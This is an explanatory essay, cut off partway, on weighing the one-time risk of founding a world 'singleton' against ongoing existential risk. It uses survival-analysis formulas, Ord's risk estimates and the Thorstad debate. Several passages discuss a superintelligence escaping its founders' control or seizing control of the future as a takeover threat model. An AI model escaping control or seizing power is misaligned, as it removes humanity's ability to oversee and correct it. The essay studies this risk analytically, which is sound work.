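# Weighing a one-time singleton gamble against ongoing existential risk: the arithmetic and its inputs

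## State risks, transition risks and the proposal for a singleton

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples of the second kind: a collapse that leaves people as foragers forever, and "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime holds global power and nobody can escape it. As a drastic remedy for such dangers, some writers have considered putting the whole world under one supreme authority, which they call a singleton. It might be a protective superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A singleton could stop wars, arms races and the careless release of dangerous technologies, but founding one could also go irreversibly wrong. Deciding whether to try means weighing a danger people would face once against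 dangers they face every year.

### State risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the two kinds of risk in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and the total risk depends on how long that condition lasts. *State vs. step risk*, a wiki article on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, uses asteroids as an example. Unless someone learns to deflect them, a collision with an asteroid of a given size is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. State risks can also be caused by people. Bostrom's example is a world of rival countries with no authority above them, where the cumulative chance of a thermonuclear war increases the longer the situation lasts.

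A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a "step risk", comes from passing from one condition to another and ends when the passage is complete. The creation of the first superintelligence is an example. If a machine's abilities rose from roughly human to far beyond human in a short time (a "fast takeoff"), the size of the danger would depend on what preparations people had made. It might hardly matter whether the takeoff lasted twenty milliseconds or twenty hours, just as running across a minefield at double speed does not halve the danger. Bostrom makes this claim only for a fast takeoff. A thirty-year takeoff would keep humanity exposed throughout, so part of its danger would accumulate over time, as a state risk does.

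Waiting therefore adds to state risk by definition. It does not by itself add to the risk of a transition that has not begun, and that risk falls if people use the time well. Bostrom expected a later superintelligence to be safer, mainly because researchers would have had longer to work on the control problem, the problem of making such a machine do what people want. He judged that if technology stayed frozen at its present level, a catastrophe within a decade would be very unlikely, so a decade's delay would add little risk. But technology keeps advancing while one project waits, and other technologies may arrive, each with its own transition risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) counts this as a drawback of delay, alongside the growing state risk. On similar grounds, Bostrom argued that the order in which technologies arrive matters. Superintelligence would reduce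 the risks of advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not reduce the risks of superintelligence, so a world that builds nanotechnology first has to survive both.

Economists have since studied risks that depend on the level of technology and how long a civilisation spends at that level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up all technology alike can lower the chance that a human-made catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the annual risk for a while. They reason that civilisation would spend less time at each level, and that a richer society would give up more for safety, so the period of low risk would arrive sooner. They allow for exceptions, such as extreme policy failures.

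According to the EA Forum, Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction, although Nick Beckstead had already mentioned it in a July 2013 essay. Ord took it up in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020) under the name "transition risk". In a question to Ord, Fitch drew practical advice from it, which was to address state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible. This is a sound rule of thumb, but it doesn't settle whether to found a singleton, because founding one is a transition meant to end a dangerous state.

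The wiki article also argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be transition risks, and human-made risks make up much the larger share. The claim that human-made risks tend to be transition risks is loose. Bostrom's anarchic world is a human-made state risk, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* likewise lists nuclear war with asteroids among the risks that accumulate over time. This matters to the case for a singleton. If nearly all the danger lay in a few transitions, a world that had survived them would have little need for a singleton to protect it. The case for one therefore requires a substantial human-made risk that lasts as long as several independent powers coexist.

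### What a singleton is

Bostrom used the word "singleton" in informal remarks published in 2002 and wrote them up in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The opposite is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers remain and none can overrule the rest.

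Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing could thwart its plans. Bostrom also includes a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else, provided it coordinates behaviour well enough across world society. A singleton may contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does, and a superintelligent machine might keep a few background conditions in force while its inhabitants hardly noticed it. However, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

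Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what suits it and all end up worse off. The leading example is the arms race, which is costly even when no war follows and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough. Bostrom adds that a singleton could prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, a seizure of power by one state or group with a decisive technological lead, and evolutionary pressures that might push humanity towards a dreadful future. *Superintelligence* applies the same reasoning to machines. A superintelligence could handle asteroids and prevent many accidents whether or not it formed a singleton, but the risks from rivalry would disappear only if it did.

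The singleton might, however, turn out to be a bad one. States turn bad too, but a bad singleton would take a whole civilisation with it: "All the eggs are in one basket." Bostrom points out that a badly governed state loses ground to its competitors. Its neighbours may invade, its people may leave, technology seeps in from abroad, and the example of better-run countries encourages reformers at home. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, because nothing would be outside it. Surveillance and similar technologies might also let it suppress every internal challenge and last for ever. Founding a singleton could itself be violent if one nation or bloc tried to impose it by force on others with significant power. Bostrom also lists the cost of extra bureaucracy, but waste on that scale would not be an existential catastrophe, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of survival chances.

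### Armstrong's question

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on existential risk at Oxford, weighs both sides of this case in *Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments*. Armstrong grants that a single government would improve matters for most large existential risks. Nuclear war would become less likely, pandemics would meet one strategy instead of many national ones, and workable regulation of synthetic biology or AI would at least be conceivable. The exception is a stable world tyranny capable of mass surveillance, which Armstrong counts as an existential risk because it would "permanently and drastically curtail" humanity's potential. Whether to push for a singleton then depends on whether the existential risk it removes exceeds the risk of tyranny it brings.

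To keep political quarrels out of the calculation, Armstrong sets a low bar for success, which a singleton meets if life under it would be no worse than under the current governments of rich democracies. Socialists and libertarians disagree about the ideal society, but nearly all of them would prefer a democratic singleton to a despotic one. Armstrong also warns that although a world government that hides nothing from its citizens may well be safer than a secretive one, this helps with the decision only if the open government would pass the comparison and the secretive one would fail it. The essay gives no figure for either side, but proposes historical research and modelling to find out how likely a tyranny is.

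One reader objected beneath the essay that a world government would inherit the troubles of existing governments, and that wars between states would turn into civil wars, secessions and terrorism. This is a good objection to a weak world government. But by Bostrom's definition, an authority that a rebellion could overthrow is not a singleton, so part of the reader's doubt is about whether anyone could establish one. Even a real singleton may fail to prevent every fatal accident or act of terror, and some yearly danger would continue under its rule.

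### Hazard rates and the survival curve

Armstrong's two quantities have different units. The danger of founding a singleton is a single probability, while the danger of doing without one is an annual rate, which gives a total risk only over a chosen number of years. Survival analysis, the mathematics behind mortality tables, can convert between the two. Anders Sandberg, another Oxford researcher, applied it to the human species in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017).

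The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If it stays at 0.1% a year, humanity survives one year with probability 0.999, two years with probability 0.999^2, and a century with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905. The chance of catastrophe within the century is therefore about 9.5%. Subtracting the hundredth root of the century's survival probability from one gives the annual rate again, since 1 − 0.905^(1/100) ≈ 0.1%.

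Multiplying an annual risk of 0.1% by a hundred gives 10% per century, which is close to the true figure, but the error grows with the annual risk. A risk of 1% a year makes catastrophe 63% likely within a century, not certain. Adding the annual risks overstates the total because it counts catastrophes in years that humanity would not have reached. Similarly, a 50% risk per century corresponds to 0.69% a year. Dividing by a hundred gives 0.5% a year, which amounts to only 39% per century.

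| Hazard per year | Chance of catastrophe in 10 years | In 100 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |

Under a constant hazard, the probability of survival declines exponentially, falling by the same fraction each year. If the hazard m acts continuously, the probability of surviving to year T is e^(−mT). At 0.1% a year, this probability falls to one half after 693 years and to one quarter after 1,386, and the average wait for the catastrophe is 1,000 years. A civilisation that has already lasted five centuries under this hazard can still expect another thousand years, because the hazard does not depend on how long the civilisation has survived. However small a constant hazard is, the probability of survival approaches zero as T increases.

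The hazard in a given year is easily confused with the chance, as seen from today, that the catastrophe falls in that year. At a constant 0.1% a year, the hazard in the thousandth year is still 0.1%, but the chance as seen from today that the catastrophe falls in that year is only about 0.037%, because humanity has a 37% chance of surviving until then.

Sandberg derived the exponential curve from a simple model in which disasters strike at a steady average rate and each has a fixed chance of killing everyone. The hazard is the rate multiplied by that chance, so one great disaster a century with a one-in-ten chance of being fatal gives 0.1% a year. Slow population recovery between disasters raises the effective hazard a little, but the curve keeps its shape over long periods. A constant rate is a fair approximation for natural dangers. Among foraminifera, shelled single-celled sea creatures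 with a good fossil record, a species' yearly chance of extinction roughly doubles between the ages of one million and forty million years, a change far too slow to show over a few millennia. New weapons and technologies can change the human-made part of the hazard within decades. Sandberg did not think anyone knew enough to draw up a sensible mortality table for humanity, and offered the curves for their qualitative lessons.

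On a chart of survival probability over time with a logarithmic vertical scale, a constant hazard is a straight line sloping downwards, and a higher hazard makes the line steeper. A transition risk is a sudden vertical drop. If a transition carries a 10% risk, the probability of survival after it is 0.9 times the probability before it, whenever it happens. If the transition leaves the later hazard unchanged, its date does not affect the chance of surviving to some point well after it. If it lowers the later hazard, an earlier transition is better, provided that going early does not make it riskier. Founding a singleton would be a transition of this second kind, with a one-time risk followed, if all went well, by a lower hazard.

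### The quantities to compare

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | establishment risk | the probability that founding the singleton itself ends in existential catastrophe | probability |
| b | baseline transition risk | the one-time risk, mainly from advanced AI, that the multipolar path would face anyway | probability |
| m | ongoing hazard | the hazard rate in the world without a singleton | per year |
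| s | residual hazard | the hazard rate that remains after a singleton is successfully in place | per year |
| d | discount rate | the yearly rate at which later value gets less weight than earlier value | per year |
| T | horizon | the length of future over which one compares the two paths | years |

Bostrom's two worries about the founding, a war over who is to rule and a ruler who turns out to be a permanent tyrant, both belong in p. The risk that a singleton starts well and goes bad centuries later belongs in s, as do the accidents and acts of terror it fails to stop. Some dangers would be beyond the power of any world order to prevent. They count toward both m and s, so founding a singleton would not remove them.

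The baseline risk b is the easiest input to forget. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats the arrival of the first superintelligence as the point at which total risk probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the machine can prevent all later ones. The second outcome is roughly a singleton. In a multipolar world, people may go through the same dangerous transition, with risk b, and end up among several superintelligences that still threaten one another, so the ongoing risk m continues. Comparing the full p with a multipolar path that has no transition therefore counts against the singleton a danger that the multipolar path may also contain.

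The discount rate d depends on a person's values, and someone who cares equally about all generations sets it to zero. It has the same unit as a hazard and the same effect in the arithmetic, because both reduce the weight of future years by a constant fraction per year. Given b, m, s, d and T, one can solve for the break-even risk p*, the establishment risk at which the gamble and the alternative are equally good.

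## Calculating the break-even risk over a fixed period

In the simplest version of the choice, people either create a singleton now, at establishment risk p, or leave the world multipolar. The ongoing hazard m and the residual hazard s stay constant over a horizon of T years, and the baseline transition risk b is zero for now. The better path has the higher chance of reaching year T without an existential catastrophe.

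On the multipolar path, that chance is e^(−mT). On the other path, humanity must get through the founding, with probability 1 − p, and then through T years at the residual hazard, with probability e^(−sT). Both have to go well, so the chance is (1 − p)e^(−sT). The gamble is better when

(1 − p)e^(−sT) > e^(−mT).

Dividing both sides by e^(−sT) leaves 1 − p > e^(−(m−s)T). The two paths are equally good when p equals

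p* = 1 − e^(−(m−s)T).

Any establishment risk below p* favours founding the singleton, and any risk above it favours leaving things alone.

Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year without a singleton and 0.02% a year with one, and the horizon is 500 years. Humanity then has a 60.7% chance of surviving without a singleton and a 90.5% chance with one already in place. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.67, so the break-even risk p* is 1 − 0.67, or 33%. If founding the singleton carried a 20% risk, the overall chance of survival would be 72.4%, which is better than 60.7%, but at a 40% risk it would fall to 54.3%.

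If the multipolar path has its own dangerous transition, with risk b, its chance of survival is multiplied by 1 − b, and p* becomes 1 − (1 − b)e^(−(m−s)T). If b is 10%, the break-even risk in the example rises from 33% to 40%.

### Break-even risks from per-century figures

Writers on existential risk usually give their estimates per century. If the risk is r per century, humanity survives n centuries with probability (1 − r)^n. Suppose also that the singleton would be perfectly safe once established, so that s is zero. This is generous to the gamble, and it reduces the formula to

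p* = 1 − (1 − r)^n.

The break-even risk is then the cumulative risk without a singleton, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole period. The table shows it for three rates. One in six is Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice*, of existential risk this century. The assumption that this rate also holds in later centuries is only for the arithmetic.

| Risk per century | p* over 1 century | Over 10 centuries | Over 100 centuries |
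|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16.7% | 83.8% | 99.999999% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Over a single century, p* equals the century's risk. Someone who considers only that century and puts its risk at 1% should refuse a founding with a 2% chance of disaster. Over ten thousand years at the same risk per century, a founding with a 60% chance of disaster would be narrowly worth it.

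The top right-hand figure is hard to accept. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has about one chance in 83 million of lasting 10,000 years, so almost any gamble looks better than doing nothing. Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, points out the same problem with the extinction rate in the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which is 0.1% a year. That rate implies about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds the first number plausible and the other two far too gloomy. The algebra behind all three is correct, but the last two assume that the rate stays constant for thousands of years, which nobody has grounds to expect.

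### How long a gamble takes to pay off

The formula also works in reverse. Given an establishment risk, one can ask how far ahead a person must look before the gamble comes out even. Solving for the number of centuries gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − r),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 20% gamble the numerator is −0.223. At a risk of 1% per century the denominator is −0.01005, so the payback time is 22.2 centuries. The table adds a milder and a more dangerous founding for comparison.

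| Risk per century | Payback time of a 5% gamble | Of a 20% gamble | Of a 50% gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.3 centuries | 1.2 centuries | 3.8 centuries |
| 1% | 5.1 | 22.2 | 69.0 |
| 0.1% | 51 | 223 | 693 |
| 0.01% | 513 | 2,231 | 6,931 |

At an existential risk of one in six per century, a 20% gamble breaks even after 122 years, within the lifetime of some people's grandchildren. At 0.01% per century, it takes about 223,000 years, which is most of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Anyone who recommends the gamble at that rate has to care about people that far in the future and believe that the singleton would still be protecting them.

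The payback time is how long it takes for the two chances of survival to become equal, and a person might reasonably want more than that. A failed founding destroys everything at the start, while any catastrophe in the multipolar world would probably come later, after many people have lived good lives. If we compare expected years of survival instead of the chance of being alive at the end, a gamble with a 20% chance of failure breaks even against a risk of 1% per century only after about 46 centuries, roughly double the 22 in the table.

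### Why the rate and the horizon can stand in for each other

The break-even risk p* depends only on the product (m − s)T, the removable hazard multiplied by time. p* is 1.0% when the product is 0.01, 9.5% when the product is 0.1, 63% when it is 1, and 99.995% when it is 10. A removable hazard of 1% per century over one century therefore gives the same break-even risk as 0.01% per century over a hundred centuries, as the first table shows.

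A tenfold error in the hazard rate changes the break-even risk, p*, exactly as much as the same error in the horizon. Someone who uses a rate of 1% per century when the true rate is 0.1% will get the same wrong answer as someone who has the right rate but looks ten times too far ahead. While the product of rate and horizon is small, a tenfold error in either changes p* nearly tenfold. Once the product passes about 5, p* is above 99%, and further overestimates hardly change the decision.

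Estimates of existential risk per century can easily be wrong by a large factor, and the break-even risk changes with them. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) used three models to estimate the expected number of existential biological catastrophes per century. Their figures range from 1.6 in a million to 2 in a hundred, as reported in Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). If a singleton removed that risk and no other, the break-even risk of establishing it, calculated over a hundred centuries, would be 0.016% at the low end and 87% at the high end.

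### Thorstad's criticism of cumulative risk

It is easy to confuse risk per century with risk over a whole horizon in these calculations. In a paper written at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher David Thorstad accuses Bostrom of a related mistake. In 2013, Bostrom imagined a billion people at a time living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10^16 future lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) would be worth at least a hundred million (10^8) lives.

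Thorstad accepts the multiplication but calls the claim misleading. The cut of 10^−8 applies to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe strikes at any time in ten million centuries. After such a cut, humanity must have at least a 10^−8 chance of surviving all of them, and with a constant risk r per century this means

(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10^−8.

Taking logarithms gives a maximum r of about 1.8 in a million. Thorstad's paper gives 1.6 in a million, a small error that doesn't affect the argument. A better chance of surviving a billion years requires an even lower risk.

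| Chance of surviving a billion years | Highest constant risk per century |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1.8 in a million |
| 1% | 0.46 in a million |
| 10% | 0.23 in a million |
| 50% | 0.07 in a million |

Many people who quote sums like Bostrom's put the risk this century at 15 to 20%. If the risk is the same in every century, it would have to be about a hundred thousand times lower than that for the chance of surviving the whole period to reach even one in 100 million. Thorstad objects that describing this as a reduction of "one millionth of one percentage point" makes an enormous fall sound tiny. The cumulative figure also draws attention to the risk in distant centuries. People alive now may be able to make their own century safer, and perhaps a few after it, but they have little influence over the risk in the millionth century.

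Reducing risk in every century can be far more cost-effective than reducing it in only one, as Thorstad shows with the biological estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that cuts biological risk by 1% in every century. If existential risk from all causes is 1% per century, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved on one of their three models. If it lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $1,800 and $5,000. The cost is a hundred times higher because, at 1% risk per century, humanity can expect to last about a hundred more centuries, and a permanent cut would help in each of them.

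Founding a singleton is an attempt to lower the hazard in every later century, which Thorstad doubts present generations can do. The formula for p* assumes that the attempt works for the whole horizon. If the singleton holds the hazard at zero for only ten centuries, and the old risk of 1% per century then returns, the break-even risk is 9.6% for any horizon of ten centuries or more. The 63% in the first table applies only if one expects the protection to last ten thousand years.

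A high p* also means less over very long horizons. If a singleton halved the risk from 1% to 0.5% per century, p* over a billion years would be practically 100%, but humanity's chance of lasting that long would be practically zero with or without the singleton. p* depends on the ratio of the two chances, which can be huge even when both are negligible.

### The replies to Thorstad

Ord responded to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* in comments on the EA Forum. He agreed that surviving a billion years requires an average risk of roughly one in a billion per year, which would give a 37% chance of lasting that long. But nautiluses have existed for about 500 million years, so risks that low do occur in nature. Bostrom's estimate requires only a small chance, say one in a million, that humanity's risk will fall to a similar level. The measure being evaluated only has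 to help humanity survive until the risk falls, not cause the fall itself.

The nautilus is weak evidence, since it is among the longest-lived of a great many lineages, most of them extinct, and it has no technology with which to destroy itself. Ord's other point is much stronger. A reader named Dan Keys gave an example of it in the discussion under *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the blog version of Thorstad's argument. Keys split the future into two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the rest of the billion, and that nobody alive today can change the second number. Raising the first from 1% to 1.01% would add 10^−8 to the chance of lasting the full billion years. That is a relative improvement of one part in a hundred, and it doesn't require cutting any risk a hundred-thousandfold.

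Thorstad replied that a constant rate can serve as a rough average when the risk varies little from century to century, but is misleading when the risk varies a lot. Those who expect the risk to fall must argue for it, because technology is usually thought to drive the risk and is advancing quickly. This shifted the dispute from the mathematics to the probability of the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level.

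In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) argues that the hypothesis needs very little probability. A 1% chance of an extremely valuable future is enough to make the expected stakes extremely high, even if the other 99% of the probability goes to models in which the future is short. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes a similar argument, while conceding that even a constant risk of 0.001% per thousand years leaves only a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years. But suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable at all, and a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, would avoid the others until it got there. Escaping the first catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if a safe future were certain to follow. The blogger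 argues that this factor of a hundred makes no difference when the future could contain 10^30 lives or more.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics*, calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". The hypothesis combines several strong claims: the risk is 10 to 20% this century, it will drop within a few centuries, the drop will be by a factor of ten thousand or a hundred thousand, and the risk will then stay low for a million years or more without exception. The probability that all of these are true could be far below 1%, and assigning 1% without evidence does not show otherwise. Chappell replied in the comments that the 1% was an illustration of how expected value works, and that Thorstad's original paper had treated calling the hypothesis inconclusive as enough to set it aside. Chappell is right that an unproven hypothesis can still account for most of the expected value, but the size of the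 probability matters, and neither side has established it. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, and describes this as a subjective judgement.

Rendall thinks a benign singleton is one of the things that might make the future safe. What makes the future safe hardly matters to whether existential risk is worth reducing, since any route to safety raises the value of surviving the present, but it matters a great deal when comparing the gamble with the multipolar world. A fall in risk that independent powers could achieve, for instance by settling other planets, lowers both m and p*. Only a fall that requires a singleton supports the gamble, because it lowers s and leaves m high.

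## Sorting the risks and choosing the figures

The formula requires values for m, s and b, and an estimate of p to compare with the result. Published estimates seldom come in that form. Most give the chance that some danger will cause a catastrophe before a certain date, and they mix one-time risks with ongoing ones. Anyone using the formula has to separate the two first, and how they do it can change the answer more than the estimates themselves do.

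### Ord's estimates over a thousand years

The best-known estimates are in *The Precipice*, where Ord estimated how likely each of several dangers was to cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years and put the total risk at one in six. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, knew of no other single source nearly as comprehensive. The table lists Ord's figures and follows *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* in dividing them into one-time and ongoing risks.

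| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI that does not pursue human values) | 1 in 10 | one-time |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | one-time |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | one-time |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | one-time |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | ongoing |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | ongoing |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | ongoing |
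| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | ongoing |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | ongoing |

A simple way to sort risks is to imagine that all technology stopped advancing tomorrow. Asteroids could still hit Earth and governments would still own nuclear warheads, so those risks are ongoing. Nobody would ever build a superintelligence, so the risk of building one is a transition risk.

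Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, held Ord's one-in-six risk per century constant and calculated an 84% risk over a thousand years. They wanted to show how short the human future would be if the danger never fell. If a singleton would be perfectly safe once established, 84% is also the break-even risk for founding one, so even an attempt with an 80% chance of disaster would be worth making.

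Applying Ord's one-in-six risk to every century is a mistake because that figure includes a one-in-ten risk from AI, and a civilisation creates its first superintelligence only once. Repeating the figure for ten centuries counts that transition ten times, which alone would make catastrophe 65% likely.

We can remove AI from the total by dividing the chance of surviving all the risks, 5/6, by the chance of surviving AI, 9/10. That leaves a 92.6% chance of surviving each century, or a risk of 7.4%, and lowers p* over ten centuries to 54%. If we instead multiply the chances of surviving each of the other risks in the table, we get a slightly higher risk of 8.7% per century and a p* of 60%, because Ord's rounded entries do not combine exactly to his total.

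Most of the remaining risk still comes from dangers that the table classes as one-time. Only the risks in the bottom five rows are ongoing, and they total 0.32% per century, which gives a p* of about 3% over a thousand years. One person's estimates can therefore give a break-even risk of 84%, 54% or 3%, depending only on which risks are treated as recurring.

The size of the estimates matters less here. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA thought this too confident for such a topic, while a reader pointed out that rounding to the nearest power of ten can by itself cause an error of about a factor of three. Tripling the 0.32% raises p* from 3% to 9%, and dividing it by three lowers p* to 1%. MichaelA also suspected that one in a thousand was too high for "other environmental damage", which includes overpopulation and species loss. Dropping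 that entry would lower p* to about 2%.

These results also assume that a singleton would remove all of the ongoing risk. Jebari and Adler expect a large reduction under what they call a world system of governance, a looser arrangement than a singleton, for much the same reasons as Bostrom and Armstrong, but they say its size is hard to predict. A singleton could even increase the risk in one row of the table, Ord's "other human-made dangers", which includes dystopian governments as well as nanotechnology, aliens and microbes from other planets. Counting that row's whole one in fifty as removable credits the singleton with preventing a disaster that it might cause.

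### Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses

The division between one-time and ongoing risk is less clear than it looks in the table. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but the weapons have remained, and the danger from them has risen and fallen with relations between governments. On this view, humanity lives with the nuclear danger rather than getting past it, and later inventions may add other permanent dangers.

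Recent events support this. In a 2024 talk, published as *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote *The Precipice*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia was running out, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for nuclear peace work had withdrawn. This rise suggests that the danger had not passed.

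The case for treating nuclear risk as a passage depends on long-term trends. The world's stockpile of warheads shrank for decades after 1986, and as societies grow richer they may become better able to withstand a nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. If both trends continued long enough, the nuclear age would look like a dangerous period with a beginning and an end. But Ord thought stockpiles would probably start to grow again.

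With Ord's figures, this dispute hardly affects the comparison, because a one-in-a-thousand risk is 0.1% if people run it once and 1% if they run it in each of ten centuries. The classification of engineered pandemics matters much more, since a one-in-thirty risk is 3.3% if people run it once and 29% over ten centuries. Moving it from the one-time to the ongoing side raises the ongoing risk from 0.32% to 3.6% per century, and p* over a thousand years from 3% to 31%.

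Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, treats this danger as a condition that begins on some future date, when advances in biology let many more people design deadly viruses and the yearly risk jumps to a higher level. Ord gives a reason to expect the risk to persist. Very few people want to start a catastrophic pandemic, but the chance that at least one of them has the means rises as the necessary skills spread.

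Ord also describes technologies that could bring the risk down again. Laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a sample of waste water, which could reveal a new pathogen before anyone has symptoms. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light would slow the spread of almost any airborne disease. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected at least two. If such defences spread faster than the skills to attack, the period of danger would be temporary.

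Forecasts from 2022 offer a little evidence on this point. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that, by various dates, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. According to Clancy, the median expert put the chance at 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. That is about 0.36% a year from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% a year for the rest of the century. The forecast annual risk therefore peaks and then falls sevenfold, as it would if the danger were temporary.

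The tournament's superforecasters, generalists with a good record on short-range questions, gave medians of 0.25%, 1.5% and 4%. The yearly rate these imply barely falls, from 0.06% to 0.05%, which looks more like a permanent risk. This is weak evidence, because nobody forecast yearly rates directly and the medians for different dates may come from different people. A pandemic that kills 1% of humanity is also far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

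### The AI risk that the multipolar world faces anyway

Removing AI from the repeated risk corrects one mistake but can introduce another, because people in a multipolar world may also build a superintelligence. They would then run the baseline transition risk b once, in addition to the ongoing hazard, so the right formula is the one that includes b:

p* = 1 − (1 − b)e^(−(m−s)T).

Suppose b is 10% and a singleton would remove a hazard that amounts to 10% per century. Over one century, the multipolar world's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of what it would be under a perfectly safe singleton, so p* is 19%. Leaving out b would give 10%, about half as much. Including b matters less over long periods. Over ten centuries, it raises p* only from 65% to 69%, because the ongoing hazard accounts for most of the risk by then.

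The same correction applies to any other one-time danger that a singleton would protect people against. The last column of the table assumes that the multipolar world faces each of Ord's non-recurring risks once, and that a singleton would protect people against all of them.

| Dangers that recur every century | Risk per century | p* over 1,000 years, counting only these | p* if the multipolar world also runs the other risks once |
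|---|---|---|---|
| All of Ord's dangers | 16.7% | 84% | 84% |
| All except AI | 7.4% | 54% | 58% |
| Nuclear, environmental and natural dangers, and engineered pandemics | 3.6% | 31% | 41% |
| Nuclear, environmental and natural dangers only | 0.32% | 3% | 20% |

The bottom row changes most. If Ord's large risks are all transitions, most of the argument for a singleton is that it would get humanity through them more safely, and lower risk in the centuries afterwards adds very little.

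This advantage disappears for any danger that the founding itself involves. If the singleton is a superintelligence, its founders also run the risk that it escapes their control. Let a be the chance of that, and q the chance that the founding fails in some other way, for instance through war or tyranny. Then 1 − p = (1 − a)(1 − q). If the AI danger is the same on both paths, so that a equals b, it cancels, and the break-even value of q is 1 − e^(−(m−s)T). In the one-century example, the 19% then combines the 10% AI danger that people face either way with a 10% risk from everything else. Including b raises the total risk founders may accept, but not the risk of war or tyranny they may accept.

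The two AI dangers need not be equal. Jebari and Adler argue that competition between great powers makes them race to develop AI with too little regard for safety, which would make *b* larger than *a*. But *a* could be larger than *b* if a project hurried to found a singleton before its rivals did.

Ord's one in ten is an imperfect value for b. He wrote that the most plausible AI catastrophe was a machine seizing control of the future, which amounts to the accidental founding of a bad singleton. MichaelA found it unclear whether the figure also covered an AI that faithfully serves a malicious group, or one that serves its operators well but makes a catastrophic mistake. Adding a separate allowance for tyranny to Ord's figure may therefore count part of the danger twice.

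Ord's 10% figure also covers the whole century, including futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence. If one were built in only half of those futures, a 10% overall risk would mean a 20% risk once someone built it. Ord also assumed that people would put serious effort into safety first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the risk at about 50% for a superintelligence created in 2022, before much of that work was done, and calls the estimate very uncertain. A person deciding whether to found a singleton at a particular date needs the risk at that date, which could be several times the average for the century.

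### The forecasting tournament

The most systematic attempt to estimate these risks is the tournament from which Clancy took the pandemic forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in those risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' arguments. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would be resolved by 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded participants for correctly predicting others' forecasts on questions that nobody can check for decades.

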